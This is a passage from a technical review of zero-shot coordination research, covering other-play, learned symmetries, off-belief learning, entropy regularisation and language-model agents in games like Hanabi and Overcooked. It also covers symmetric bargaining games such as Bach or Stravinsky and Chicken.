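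Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with such a tie-breaking rule is optimal in the label-free coordination problem. Because of the random renumbering, designers who all use the same algorithm in effect play a mixture of policies that no symmetry changes, so the mixture's expected return equals its other-play score. No shared algorithm can therefore do better than the highest other-play score. Designers who break ties in the same way reach that score because they all choose equivalent policies.

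They also proved that when all designers use the best available shared algorithm, none can gain by being the only one to switch. Suppose one could. Then all designers in interchangeable positions could adopt the new algorithm with some small probability. Usually at most one of them would use it, so the average payoff would rise. That is impossible, because the shared algorithm was already the best available.

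In their experiments, Treutlein and colleagues used a tie-breaking rule that needs no knowledge of the game. It relies on an untrained neural network with random weights.

1. The designer trains K policies with other-play.
2. Each policy plays 2,048 episodes under random relabelings.
3. The program rewrites each episode without names. The first action to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. An agent that pulls lever 2 twice gets the record 0, 0, and one that pulls lever 2 and then lever 1 gets 0, 1.
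4. The random network turns each rewritten episode into a number.
5. The designer averages these numbers for each policy, counting the agents in both orders, and keeps the policy with the highest average.

The numbers have no meaning and work like the hash values programmers use to give each file or record its own key. The designers only need to have the same network. Treutlein and colleagues proved that random scores of this kind almost surely break every tie, but only for a slightly different version in which the scores also depend on the game, and only if there are finitely many tied policies, counting equivalent ones as one.

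They tested the method on the two-round lever game and on a second game with three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds of the second game, the agents get 1 if they match on lever 1 or lever 2 and −1 otherwise. In the last round, they get 1 if agent 1 pulls lever 3, whatever agent 2 does. The last round makes the agents distinguishable, so after a mismatch they can follow a rule such as "agent 2 switches and agent 1 stays". But "agent 1 switches and agent 2 stays" works equally well. The agents can also either repeat or switch after a match, so four incompatible policies achieve the best possible score of 2.

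For each game, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies and divided them into 10 sets of 32. Each set stood for one designer, who could choose among up to 32 policies. The table shows the average cross-play score between designers, also averaged over 20 random networks.

| Number of policies to choose from (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round lever game (highest other-play score ½) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
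| Three-lever game (highest other-play score 2) | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

With K = 1 there is nothing to choose from, so the first column shows plain other-play. In the two-round game, the 320 policies divided 51% to 49% between the two plans, and the score of −0.03 is close to the 0 expected from an even split.

Larger values of K help because a designer can choose the winning policy only if a training run has found it. In the two-round game, a designer with two policies lacks the winner about a quarter of the time, while a designer with eight lacks it about once in 250 times. In the three-lever game, the rarest of the four policies made up 16% of the total. If the network ranks that policy highest, a designer with eight policies still lacks it about a quarter of the time.

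Training for both games took about three days on a 2017 laptop. In a game like Hanabi, training 32 policies and using only one would take far more computation, and there could be many more than four ways to tie. The experiments confirm that the method works in games small enough to analyse by hand, but they are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Sharing ideas but not details

Researchers began studying zero-shot coordination to stop agents from depending on arbitrary conventions. Yet the best solution to the formal problem is itself an arbitrary convention about which policy to choose, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem does not capture what researchers wanted.

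Their results support this. They consider "repeat" the sensible policy in the two-round game, but only 4 of the 20 random networks ranked it above "switch". A newcomer who repeats whatever worked would fail with agents using any of the other 16.

The three-lever game also poses a problem because none of the tied policies is a natural choice. Each makes one particular agent switch after a mismatch, and the choice of agent is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random after a mismatch. If the agents also repeat their choices after a match, this policy scores 1.5 instead of 2, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem includes it. But plain other-play averaged only 0.90 when agents from different runs were paired, so designers without a shared tie-breaking rule would do better if they all adopted the 1.5-point policy.

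A shared rule can still be useful. A central authority could publish one for all designers to follow, and a common preference for simple policies could justify "repeat" without an announcement. Agreeing on a rule is easy when everyone has the same reward, but harder when the chosen policy gives one side more than the other.

Shared names can also break ties, if designers have them. Hayler and colleagues gave language models a one-round game in which many combinations of actions earn the full reward of 1. DeepSeek V3.2 described the rewarded combinations as (0, 0), (1, 0) and every matching pair from (2, 2) to (10, 10). It chose action 6 because it is the middle of the range from 2 to 10. This works with a partner who sees the same numbers and also looks for the middle, but random renumbering would make it useless. If DeepSeek's description is right, the game also had a solution that does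 not depend on numbering. Player 2 can choose action 0, the only one of its actions that earns the full reward with two different actions of player 1, and player 1 can choose either of those two.

Treutlein and colleagues propose a revised problem in which designers may agree on high-level ideas but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes a separate program and trains an agent on a randomly drawn game. Designers could presumably agree to "use other-play", and perhaps to "repeat what worked", but not to use a particular random network. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and they offer no formal version. Wolski and colleagues took a step towards testing this setup by comparing 22 variants of one program.

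The revised, label-free problem is closer to how the field works. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, other-play and several later methods share the premise that agents can coordinate if training suppresses arbitrary conventions. A random tie-breaking network, however, adds such a convention.

### Harsanyi and Selten's requirement

Economists sought solutions that ignore labels long before anyone trained agents this way. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed criteria for choosing one equilibrium in any noncooperative game, including games that model bargaining. They required isomorphic games to have corresponding solutions, so renaming the players or their actions cannot change which equilibrium is selected. Their isomorphisms may also multiply a player's payoffs by a positive constant or add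 a constant to them, much like the scale invariance that Nash required of a bargaining solution. Treutlein and colleagues leave out these payoff changes for simplicity.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) illustrates the older argument with a colour-naming version of the lever game, and presents the work of Hu, Treutlein and their colleagues as applying it to zero-shot coordination. It adds that respecting a game's symmetries does not hurt players who play it repeatedly.

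That last point depends on how a theory treats games with several rounds. Harsanyi and Selten worked with a standard form that splits each player into separate agents, one for each history the player might face. Its symmetries can rename the levers in the second round without renaming them in the first. "The lever we both just pulled" then no longer identifies a lever, so the players have to choose at random in both rounds.

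In the two-round game with ten equal levers, this lowers the score a lot. Random play scores −0.8 per round, or −1.6 in total. Other-play also scores −0.8 in the first round. In the second, the agents repeat their choice after a match and earn 1, while after a mismatch they choose between the two levers they just pulled and average 0, which brings their expected total to −0.7. With two levers, however, random play scores 0, no worse than other-play with unbroken ties. Communication suffers in the same way as memory, because players in the standard form could never learn what each other's messages mean.

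Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the standard form has too many symmetries for these games, while their own formulation can have too few. They only sketch this comparison, which requires translating their games into Harsanyi and Selten's framework, and they leave open whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would avoid both problems. There may be no single right notion. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017), who build on Harsanyi and Selten's definition, link each set of symmetries to a frame, roughly a description of the game that the players have in common. On this view, the right symmetries depend on how much of a description the players share.

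The way a designer writes a game down can also change its symmetries. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* gives an example in which the two players are interchangeable until someone writes the game as a sequence of moves, where one of them has to go first. Two designers who write the same game in different forms could therefore give other-play different symmetries, and their agents might fail to coordinate even if they share a tie-breaking rule.

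## Results in fully cooperative games

Because a designer may not know the right symmetries, researchers have tried learning them from experience, doing without them, or giving agents something else to coordinate on. They tested these methods in games where both agents receive the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

### Learning symmetries from trained policies

An ordinary symmetry must leave every reward and transition in the game unchanged, which can be too strict. Suppose two agents earn 1 immediately if both choose action 0, and earn 1 a step later if both choose action 1. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry and other-play does not account for it. But "always 0" and "always 1" are equally good and incompatible, like two interchangeable levers.

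In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) proposed a wider class of transformations that includes such swaps. An expected return symmetry renames actions and observations so that optimal self-play policies become other optimal self-play policies. It need not preserve anything else about the game.

The exact definition covers only policies that explore. In every situation, such a policy chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the expected return after choosing a and α is a fixed positive number that controls exploration. Let Π* be the set of policies of this form with the highest self-play return. A renaming φ is an expected return symmetry if φ(π) belongs to Π* for every π in Π*. The definition requires exploration because an optimal policy that didn't explore would never reach many situations, and a renaming could change its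 behaviour there arbitrarily without lowering its return. Every ordinary symmetry meets the definition because it preserves the return of every policy.

A designer can learn these symmetries by playing the game, without knowing its rules:

1. Train several policies by self-play and freeze them.
2. Pick two actions to swap.
3. Train a neural network to rename observations in a way that suits this swap. The network's reward is the return that the frozen policies earn after the renaming.
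4. Repeat this for other swaps, and keep the renamings that best preserve the return.
5. Train new policies with other-play, using these renamings as the list of symmetries.

For Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues also rewarded renamings that still work when combined and that cancel out when applied twice, as a swap should. They simulated five designers for each method. Each designer using the new method trained six self-play policies, tried 64 random swaps and kept 11 renamings. Designers using ordinary other-play were given all 120 ways of reordering the colours.

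| Training method in two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with 120 ordinary symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned symmetries removed most of the gap between self-play and cross-play, although nobody had told the designers that colours are interchangeable. The wider class of symmetries may also discourage private codes that treat all colours alike. But Hu and colleagues had scored 15.32 with ordinary other-play and a different learning algorithm, so the advantage of the wider class may depend on the algorithm.

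The results are much weaker in Overcooked V2, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soups and may have different information about the recipe. Muglich and colleagues used one kitchen layout and a variant of step 3 that looks for renamings that make one frozen policy work with another. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between them shrank from about 156 points to 12, nearly all because agents did worse with their own partners. Muglich and colleagues present the narrower gap as more consistent coordination, but agents that score poorly with every partner also have a small gap.

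Like other-play, the method considers only one-to-one renamings of actions and observations. No such renaming turns "repeat" into "switch" in the two-round lever game, so the tie between them remains. The method also depends heavily on which self-play policies the designer trains in the first step.

### Training without a list of symmetries

Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and others proposed in 2021, changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. It starts from a fixed reference policy, such as random play. The agent learns a new policy while assuming that all past actions came from the reference policy and all future actions will come from the new one.

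The effect appears in Cat and Dog, where Alice can signal with a light or remove a wall. If Alice had used the light at random, Bob would learn nothing about the animal from it, so the light never acquires a meaning. Bob sees the animal once the wall is gone, whatever Alice's reason for removing it, so she learns to remove it despite the penalty. The new policy can then serve as the reference policy for another round of training, and the process can repeat.

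In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained off-belief agents through six such levels. The agents averaged 24.30 points with partners from other runs and 24.35 with their own. But each run took more than 240 hours, and the method needs access to the game's simulator to generate imagined histories. It can also discard useful information. In a two-round game with three levers, agents that match in the first round should repeat their choice, and agents that don't should both move to the lever that neither pulled. Muglich and colleagues report that other-play finds this plan, while off-belief agents treat each other's first choice as random and keep choosing at random.

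Forkel and colleagues got slightly better results in Hanabi by greatly increasing one number in ordinary self-play, the size of the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and many learning algorithms give agents a small bonus for it so that they keep exploring. After training, Forkel and colleagues removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action.

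In one game with three actions, two agents each get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play settles on the first or second action, so agents from different runs may score −2 together. A strong entropy bonus keeps the first two actions equally likely. If the partner chooses each of them with probability p, either one earns 2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p on average, while the third earns 1. The third action therefore becomes the most likely, and agents from any two runs score 1 together.

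Forkel and colleagues proved that every fully cooperative game has a finite threshold for the size of the bonus. Above this threshold, training converges from any starting point to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes an idealised learner that stores separate probabilities for every history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of their paper extended the result to ordinary training with noisy steps, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now only conjecture that the extension holds.

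Raising the coefficient on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased their cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. With four players, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Self-play can therefore do far better than the score of 4.02 that Muglich and colleagues report for plain self-play, which they trained with the same type of algorithm.

The single policy that training reaches may be bad. Suppose removing the wall in Cat and Dog carries a penalty of 8, leaving a total reward of 2, and Alice can instead end the game for 1. She should remove the wall, but a strong entropy bonus makes Bob guess partly at random even when he can see the animal, so she learns to end the game. In the ten-lever game, a strong bonus makes training favour the nine levers that other-play learns to avoid, because the tenth lever is not the best reply to a partner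 that pulls all ten about equally often. In the card game Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only with a bonus so large that agents hardly learned to play.

### Other-play in different programs

Most of these cross-play scores come from pairing agents trained by the same program with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies, eight with each of 22 variants of one program, and discarded the variants that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Their results suggest that same-program scores are also a fair guide to how well other-play agents play together in Yokai when their programs differ in detail.

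For the remaining variants, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was 4.61 to 5.17 points when the paired policies came from the same variant and 4.75 to 4.94 when they came from different ones. The differences in code therefore lowered scores little or not at all beyond the loss from pairing policies from separate training runs. That loss can still be large, since earlier results for other-play in Yokai show 6.6 points in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play.

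A designer who happened to write one of the discarded variants would have an agent that plays badly with everybody, though a self-play test would reveal this before release. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one coordination method, so other methods may be more sensitive to such details. Forkel and colleagues found that plain self-play is more sensitive in Hanabi, where changing one coefficient turned poor cross-play into nearly perfect cross-play.

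### Adding shared attention

The method in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, called MATE, lets each agent see where its partner is looking, so that the two can settle on one of several identical options. It adds three things to other-play:

- Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image it receives.
- At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into its own current names and positions.
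- An extra training objective rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. An object detector identifies the relevant objects during training.

In the simplest test, two agents must pick the same one of five cards. Each sees the cards with their colours and positions shuffled differently, and they have seven steps to look around before each makes a private choice. Other-play agents match about one time in five, the rate expected by chance, whether or not they trained together. MATE agents match 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs. Without the partner's map or the extra objective, they match only at chance with either kind of partner. Without other-play, they match every time with their own partners but only at chance with others.

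This game strongly favours MATE, because the other agents receive no information about their partners. The test shows that strangers can use attention as a signal if both designers build their agents to share attention maps in the same format. Two independent companies would have to agree on that in advance.

The other two tests are fairer. In Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must collect apples together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for plain self-play. In one Overcooked V2 layout, MATE scored 132.2, other-play 116.8 and strong entropy regularisation 125.3. However, the scores for other-play and entropy regularisation have standard errors of more than 10 points.

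An earlier study had reported only 47 for other-play on this layout. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* attributes the improvement to centring the images that agents receive on the agent instead of using a fixed grid. With the fixed grid, agents developed conventions tied to particular positions, and swapping the names of ingredients could not remove them. Centring the images added about 70 points, while shared attention added about 15.

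### Language models and "natural" conventions

Language models can play these games from a written description, without training on them. The names in a description can suggest conventions. Hayler and colleagues studied models in nine small games. Some models chose each action as they played, and others wrote a program that played for them. In both cases, the researchers told the models that they would play with independent partners and should aim for a high score.

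The disagreement between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 over whether a light means a cat or a dog turned out to be typical. Many of the programs put cat before dog and on before off, and so matched "on" with cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which makes "off" mean cat. Alphabetical order is no more reliable, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it stopped doing so and almost always turned on the light. It did this for both animals, so the light carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall when playing Alice, and when playing Bob they declined to guess from the light alone.

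Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers add a shared text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to their prompts. Their handwritten version instructs a model to avoid any policy that "assumes the existence of arbitrary conventions". The model should check whether it could replace its signal with an equivalent one, or swap the roles of two interchangeable players. The text expresses the idea behind other-play in words, and the model has to find the symmetries itself.

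| Average score in Cat and Dog | Without the shared text | With the shared text |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast choosing actions, paired with itself | −0.75 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2 choosing actions, paired with itself | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Programs by five models, in self-play | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Programs by five models, paired with other models' programs | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5, the best that strangers can do in this game. When models chose each action, the shared text reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2. For programs, it helped much less, except in Cat and Dog and one other game.

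The text can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game modelled on Cat and Dog, two players can try a signal, see whether it worked and then keep using it. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 without the text. With the text, it chose the safe option in every round and averaged exactly 50. The text did not distinguish clearly enough between harmful arbitrary conventions and those that players establish during the game, which both players have seen work.

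An automated search found a shorter text. It advises a model to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this text than with the handwritten one.

### Coding agents that test their policies

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results from programs written by newer models. Each model worked for up to two hours with ordinary coding tools. It could write a policy, run it with itself, study the results and revise it, but it could not see the game's source code or test the policy with other agents' policies. The finished program played without help from the model.

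The first table shows cross-play scores in six Overcooked V2 layouts. The second shows them in three versions of Yokai, which differ in the number of cards and in whether the players have perfect memory. A dash means Chirra and colleagues give no score.

| Overcooked V2 | Demo Cook Simple | Demo Cook Wide | Grounded Simple | Grounded Ring | Test-time Simple | Test-time Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
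| Self-play training | 36 | 40 | −55 | −12 | −81 | −30 |
| Other-play | 47 | 62 | 4 | −9 | −3 | −11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 174 | 162 | 129 | 133 | 155 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 197 | 193 | 130 | 130 | 168 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 191 | 211 | 137 | 150 | 155 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 | 203 | 134 | 130 | 172 | 218 |

| Yokai | 9 cards, perfect memory | 9 cards, imperfect memory | 16 cards, perfect memory |
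|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 1.6 | – | 0.0 |
| Strong entropy regularisation | 4.1 | – | – |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 2.8 | – | – |
| Other-play | 4.8 | 0.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The coding agents beat other-play everywhere except in the first version of Yokai, where GPT-5.6 Sol equalled it. In Demo Cook Simple, other-play reaches 116.8 with better-chosen images, so the margin is smaller than it looks, but the coding agents' score of 174 is still well ahead. Programs written by different models also worked together, scoring higher than the best earlier results for agents trained by a single method.

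The later study used newer models and let them test and revise their programs, while those in Hayler and colleagues' study wrote theirs in one attempt. Newer models alone do not explain the improvement. When Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol choose Alice's actions in Cat and Dog, it removed the wall at most 11% of the time, far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 removed it 74% of the time when it reasoned at length and never when it reasoned briefly. Chirra and colleagues compared ways of generating programs and found that repeated revision was probably essential for consistently good cross-play.

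The two studies also gave different instructions. Chirra and colleagues told each model not to assume that its partner used the same strategy, roles or signals, and not to rely on a private convention. These instructions are close to a coordination-friendly definition. When the researchers asked the models to maximise self-play instead, the stronger models produced programs with larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. More capable models are therefore better at both inventing and avoiding private conventions, and the stated goal affects which they do. The two studies used different games, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

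Knowledge that the models share from earlier training may also help them coordinate. Both Claude models could name all six Overcooked V2 layouts, though no model could reconstruct one exactly. GPT-6 Astra could name none of them but still beat other-play in all six. The coding agents also did well on two new layouts. On one, four models scored between 45 and 69 with partners from other runs of the same model, compared with 31 for self-play training. The models had not memorised solutions to these layouts, but they may still share habits that agents trained from scratch lack. Chirra and colleagues worded the instructions differently for each run, which rules out conventions that depend on identical prompts but not those from similar training data.

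The trained methods still do best in Hanabi when agents play with partners trained the same way. The table also includes two other kinds of partner: bots trained on records of human games, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows written conventions popular with human players.

| Method in two-player Hanabi | Partners from other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
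| Strong entropy regularisation | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents trained with strong entropy regularisation were almost perfectly compatible with each other, but when paired with the bots trained on human games, they did no better than plain self-play agents. Off-belief agents did much better with those bots, but not with Will-Hanabi. A high score between runs of one method is therefore weak evidence of how well its agents will play with partners that learned in another way.

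The method in the last row combines two approaches. Chirra and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a program from the written conventions. They then trained a neural network by self-play, with a strong entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the program's choices. The network kept nearly all of the cross-play score of the best trained agents and did better than any other method with both kinds of bot. Adopting a partner's conventions is easy in Hanabi because both players receive the same score, so neither has to accept a smaller share.

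## Applying other-play when the bargainers are interchangeable

Other-play can help bargainers even when each has its own payoff, as long as they are interchangeable. Bargainers are interchangeable if some symmetry of the game swaps them. To use other-play here, a designer needs a definition of symmetry that tracks which bargainer gets which payoff.

### Symmetries when each player has its own payoff

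Nash gave such a definition in 1951, and *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* restates it for games in which each player acts once. A symmetry renames the players' actions and may also exchange the players. It must meet two conditions:

- All of one player's actions become actions of a single player, either the same one or the other.
- Payoffs move with the players. If player 1 takes player 2's place, player 1's payoff from any pair of actions must equal player 2's payoff from the renamed pair.

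Two players can be interchangeable even if their roles look different. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Swapping the players alone would change the game, but swapping them and also reversing heads and tails for one of them leaves it unchanged.

The definition extends easily to games with several rounds. Treutlein and colleagues built their shared-reward definition by narrowing one that Kang and Kim wrote in 2012 for games with separate rewards. A designer can restore separate rewards by applying the second condition above to the rewards in every state and keeping the conditions on states and observations.

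Nash also proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, one that none of the game's symmetries changes. Interchangeable players can therefore always aim for such an equilibrium, though its payoffs may be low.

As with a shared reward, finding the symmetries can be as hard as checking whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* proves that this holds even for deciding whether any symmetry exchanges the players. Polynomial-time algorithms exist if the number of actions per player is bounded, or if the designer looks only for player swaps that leave action names unchanged. Finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is, in the worst case, as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium (both problems are PPAD-complete). When the players share one payoff, gradient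 descent is about the best general method (the problem is CLS-complete). Finding such an equilibrium is easier in two-player zero-sum games and in games with so many symmetries that only a few distinct types of action remain.

### Whether to swap players, and whose payoff to maximise

With player swaps, an agent may have to play the part written for either seat at the table.

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, explain why useful advice to symmetric players has to describe a single strategy that both can follow. If the players have no commonly known names, telling them that one should demand 80 tokens and the other 40 doesn't help, because neither knows which one is meant. If both designers know which agent will be the buyer and which the seller, however, those roles can serve as names. Including the swap of the two agents among other-play's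 symmetries would then throw away information that the agents could have used.

The designer must also decide whether each agent should maximise its own payoff or the total. This choice doesn't change how finished policies rank. When two agents come from one joint policy and the relabelings include a player swap, both players follow the same mixture of behaviour, so each expects exactly half the total.

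Whether agents maximise their own payoff or the total does matter during training. An agent that maximises its own payoff takes its partner's behaviour as given, so learning can converge only to an equilibrium. Agents that maximise the total may settle on behaviour that either designer would be tempted to abandon.

The other-play scores given here for the token game, Bach or Stravinsky, Chicken and tags were derived from the payoffs, not measured in training runs.

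### Dividing 120 tokens without the cap

Suppose both players value all 120 tokens equally, unlike in the capped token problem. They play the Nash demand game with whole-number demands, and one run of self-play has produced a policy in which player 1 demands 80 and player 2 demands 40. With random swaps, each player is equally likely to follow either part of this policy, independently of the other player. The table shows the four equally likely outcomes.

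| | Player 2 demands 80 | Player 2 demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 80** | 0, 0 | 80, 40 |
| **Player 1 demands 40** | 40, 80 | 40, 40 |

The totals are 0, 120, 120 and 80, so the policy's other-play score is 80. Two agents that both demand 60 always claim all 120 tokens, and swapping them changes nothing, so their score is 120.

More generally, if one player demands x tokens, with x above 60, and the other demands the rest, the average total is 120 − x/2. Even a 61–59 split averages only 89.5, because two agents that both demand 61 get nothing.

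When neither agent knows which of them is player 1, only the equal split lets them claim all 120. To score 120, their demands must always add up to exactly 120. Both seats draw their demands independently from the same mixture, so this can happen only if the mixture contains a single demand, 60. Other-play with swaps therefore picks 60–60 without any instruction to be fair.

The original version of other-play, without player swaps, does not pick the 60–60 split. A player who demands 80 gets either 80 or nothing, so each demand can be identified by its payoffs, and renaming the demands would change the game. Because the only symmetry left is the trivial one, other-play is the same as self-play, and 80–40, 47–73 and 60–60 all score 120.

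Even with swaps, training may fail to find the equal split. If the partner demands 80 half the time and 40 half the time, an agent gets 40 on average whether it demands 80 or 40. Demanding 60 would give it only 30 on average, because the deal would still fail whenever the partner demanded 80. For agents that maximise their own payoff, the unequal policy is therefore an equilibrium even after random swapping.

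Maximising the total does not remove such traps. Agents that demand 80 a quarter of the time and 40 the rest of the time score 90 in total, and no small change to their shared policy improves that score. A designer who trains several times can recognise these failures by their scores of 80 and 90, since the equal split scores 120.

### When there is nothing to divide equally

Some bargaining problems have no equal split. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Their payoffs are (3, 2) if both choose Bach, (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky, and (0, 0) if they choose different concerts. The player swap also exchanges the concerts' names, so that it maps each player's favourite to the other's.

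Symmetric players must insist on their own favourite with the same probability q. They meet if one insists and the other gives way, so each player's average payoff is

3q(1 − q) + 2q(1 − q) = 5q(1 − q).

This is largest at q = ½, where each gets 1.25. But if the partner insists half the time, a designer can raise their own agent's average to 1.5 by making it always insist, which lowers the partner's to 1. In equilibrium, insisting and giving way must give the same average payoff, so 3(1 − q) = 2q and q = 0.6. Each player then gets 1.2. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) gives the general formula for this payoff, hl/(h + l), where h is a player's payoff at their preferred concert and l is their payoff at the other.

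Self-play does no worse than other-play. If half the runs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky, agents from different runs choose the same option half the time and average 1.25 each. If something the designers share, such as the order of the actions in their code, leads four fifths of the runs to settle on Bach, the averages rise to 2 for player 1 and 1.4 for player 2. Both players are then better off than under other-play, which would remove the shared bias.

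A coin toss that both players can see would give each 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues consider this the most reasonable way to play the symmetric game, but standard training doesn't necessarily lead to it. They note that LOLA, a learning algorithm in which each agent accounts for how the other learns, would also fail to coordinate here unless modified.

A designer who maximises the total should look for symmetries before adding up the payoffs. The payoffs total 5 at either concert, so in the summed game the concerts look like two identical levers. If the agents know their roles, they could agree to go to player 1's favourite, but the designer can't tell from the summed payoffs which concert that is.

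Symmetric play is more valuable when a mismatch can be disastrous. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −10. In the symmetric equilibrium each driver swerves 90% of the time, so they crash once in a hundred games. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* gives each player's payoff as 0.1, but it should be −0.1, because a driver who swerves gets 0 nine times in ten and −1 once in ten.

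Drivers who look for an asymmetric equilibrium may each choose the one that favors them, and then both go straight and crash. Even if self-play runs split evenly between the two asymmetric equilibria, agents paired from different runs crash a quarter of the time.

| Average payoff per player | Bach or Stravinsky | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided self-play runs, in cross-play | 1.25 | −2.5 |
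| Symmetric equilibrium | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Best symmetric play | 1.25 | 0 |
| Coin toss that both players see | 2.5 | 0 |

The best symmetric play in Chicken is always to swerve. Other-play agents should learn this if they maximise their total payoff, but any partner that goes straight can exploit them.

### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can use chance to tell themselves apart. Haller and Crawford (1990) studied this in *Learning How to Cooperate* for players with identical preferences, who can use an early success as a precedent for later rounds. In the colour-naming game, for example, each of three colours pays 12 to players who both name it, and a fourth pays 10. The players can pick one of the three better colours at random and, if they match, keep it. If they don't match, each either repeats its own colour or copies the other's, with equal probability. Their long-run average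 payoff is 12.

In Bach or Stravinsky, both players begin by choosing at random whether to insist on their own favourite or give way. If both insist or both give way, they have behaved alike and must choose at random again. Once one insists and the other gives way, they have chosen the same concert, and both know who insisted. They can use that difference to tell themselves apart and follow different plans from then on.

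Interchangeable bargainers still need a convention for what to do next. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, pointed out that this brings back the original problem for players with identical preferences, as in the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-round lever game.

Bhaskar found that a small conflict of interest can break this tie. In two rounds of Bach or Stravinsky, if the players will return to whichever concert they first agree on, winning the first round is worth 6 and losing it is worth 4. Each player then insists on their preferred concert about 63% of the time, and they often fail to meet. If they will instead go to the other concert in the second round, both get 5 whoever wins the first. Neither gains by winning, so each insists only half the time and they meet more often.

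The advantage of taking turns grows as the game gets longer. The table shows each player's average payoff per round in the symmetric equilibrium. In the second row, the game never ends, but each round counts 90% as much as the one before. The last row shows the limit as that percentage approaches 100%.

| Bach or Stravinsky | Keep the first agreement | Take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds | 1.48 | 1.55 |
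| Endless game, each round counts 90% as much as the last | 1.96 | 2.27 |
| Endless game, very patient players | 2.00 | 2.50 |

Very patient players who keep the first agreement average only 2, which is what the loser gets, because each holds out so long for the better role that the delay cancels its entire advantage. Kuzmics and colleagues proved more generally that, within a simple class of strategies, no symmetric equilibrium can be both unequal and close to fully efficient, however patient the players are. Efficiency therefore requires equal treatment here, even if the players don't care about fairness.

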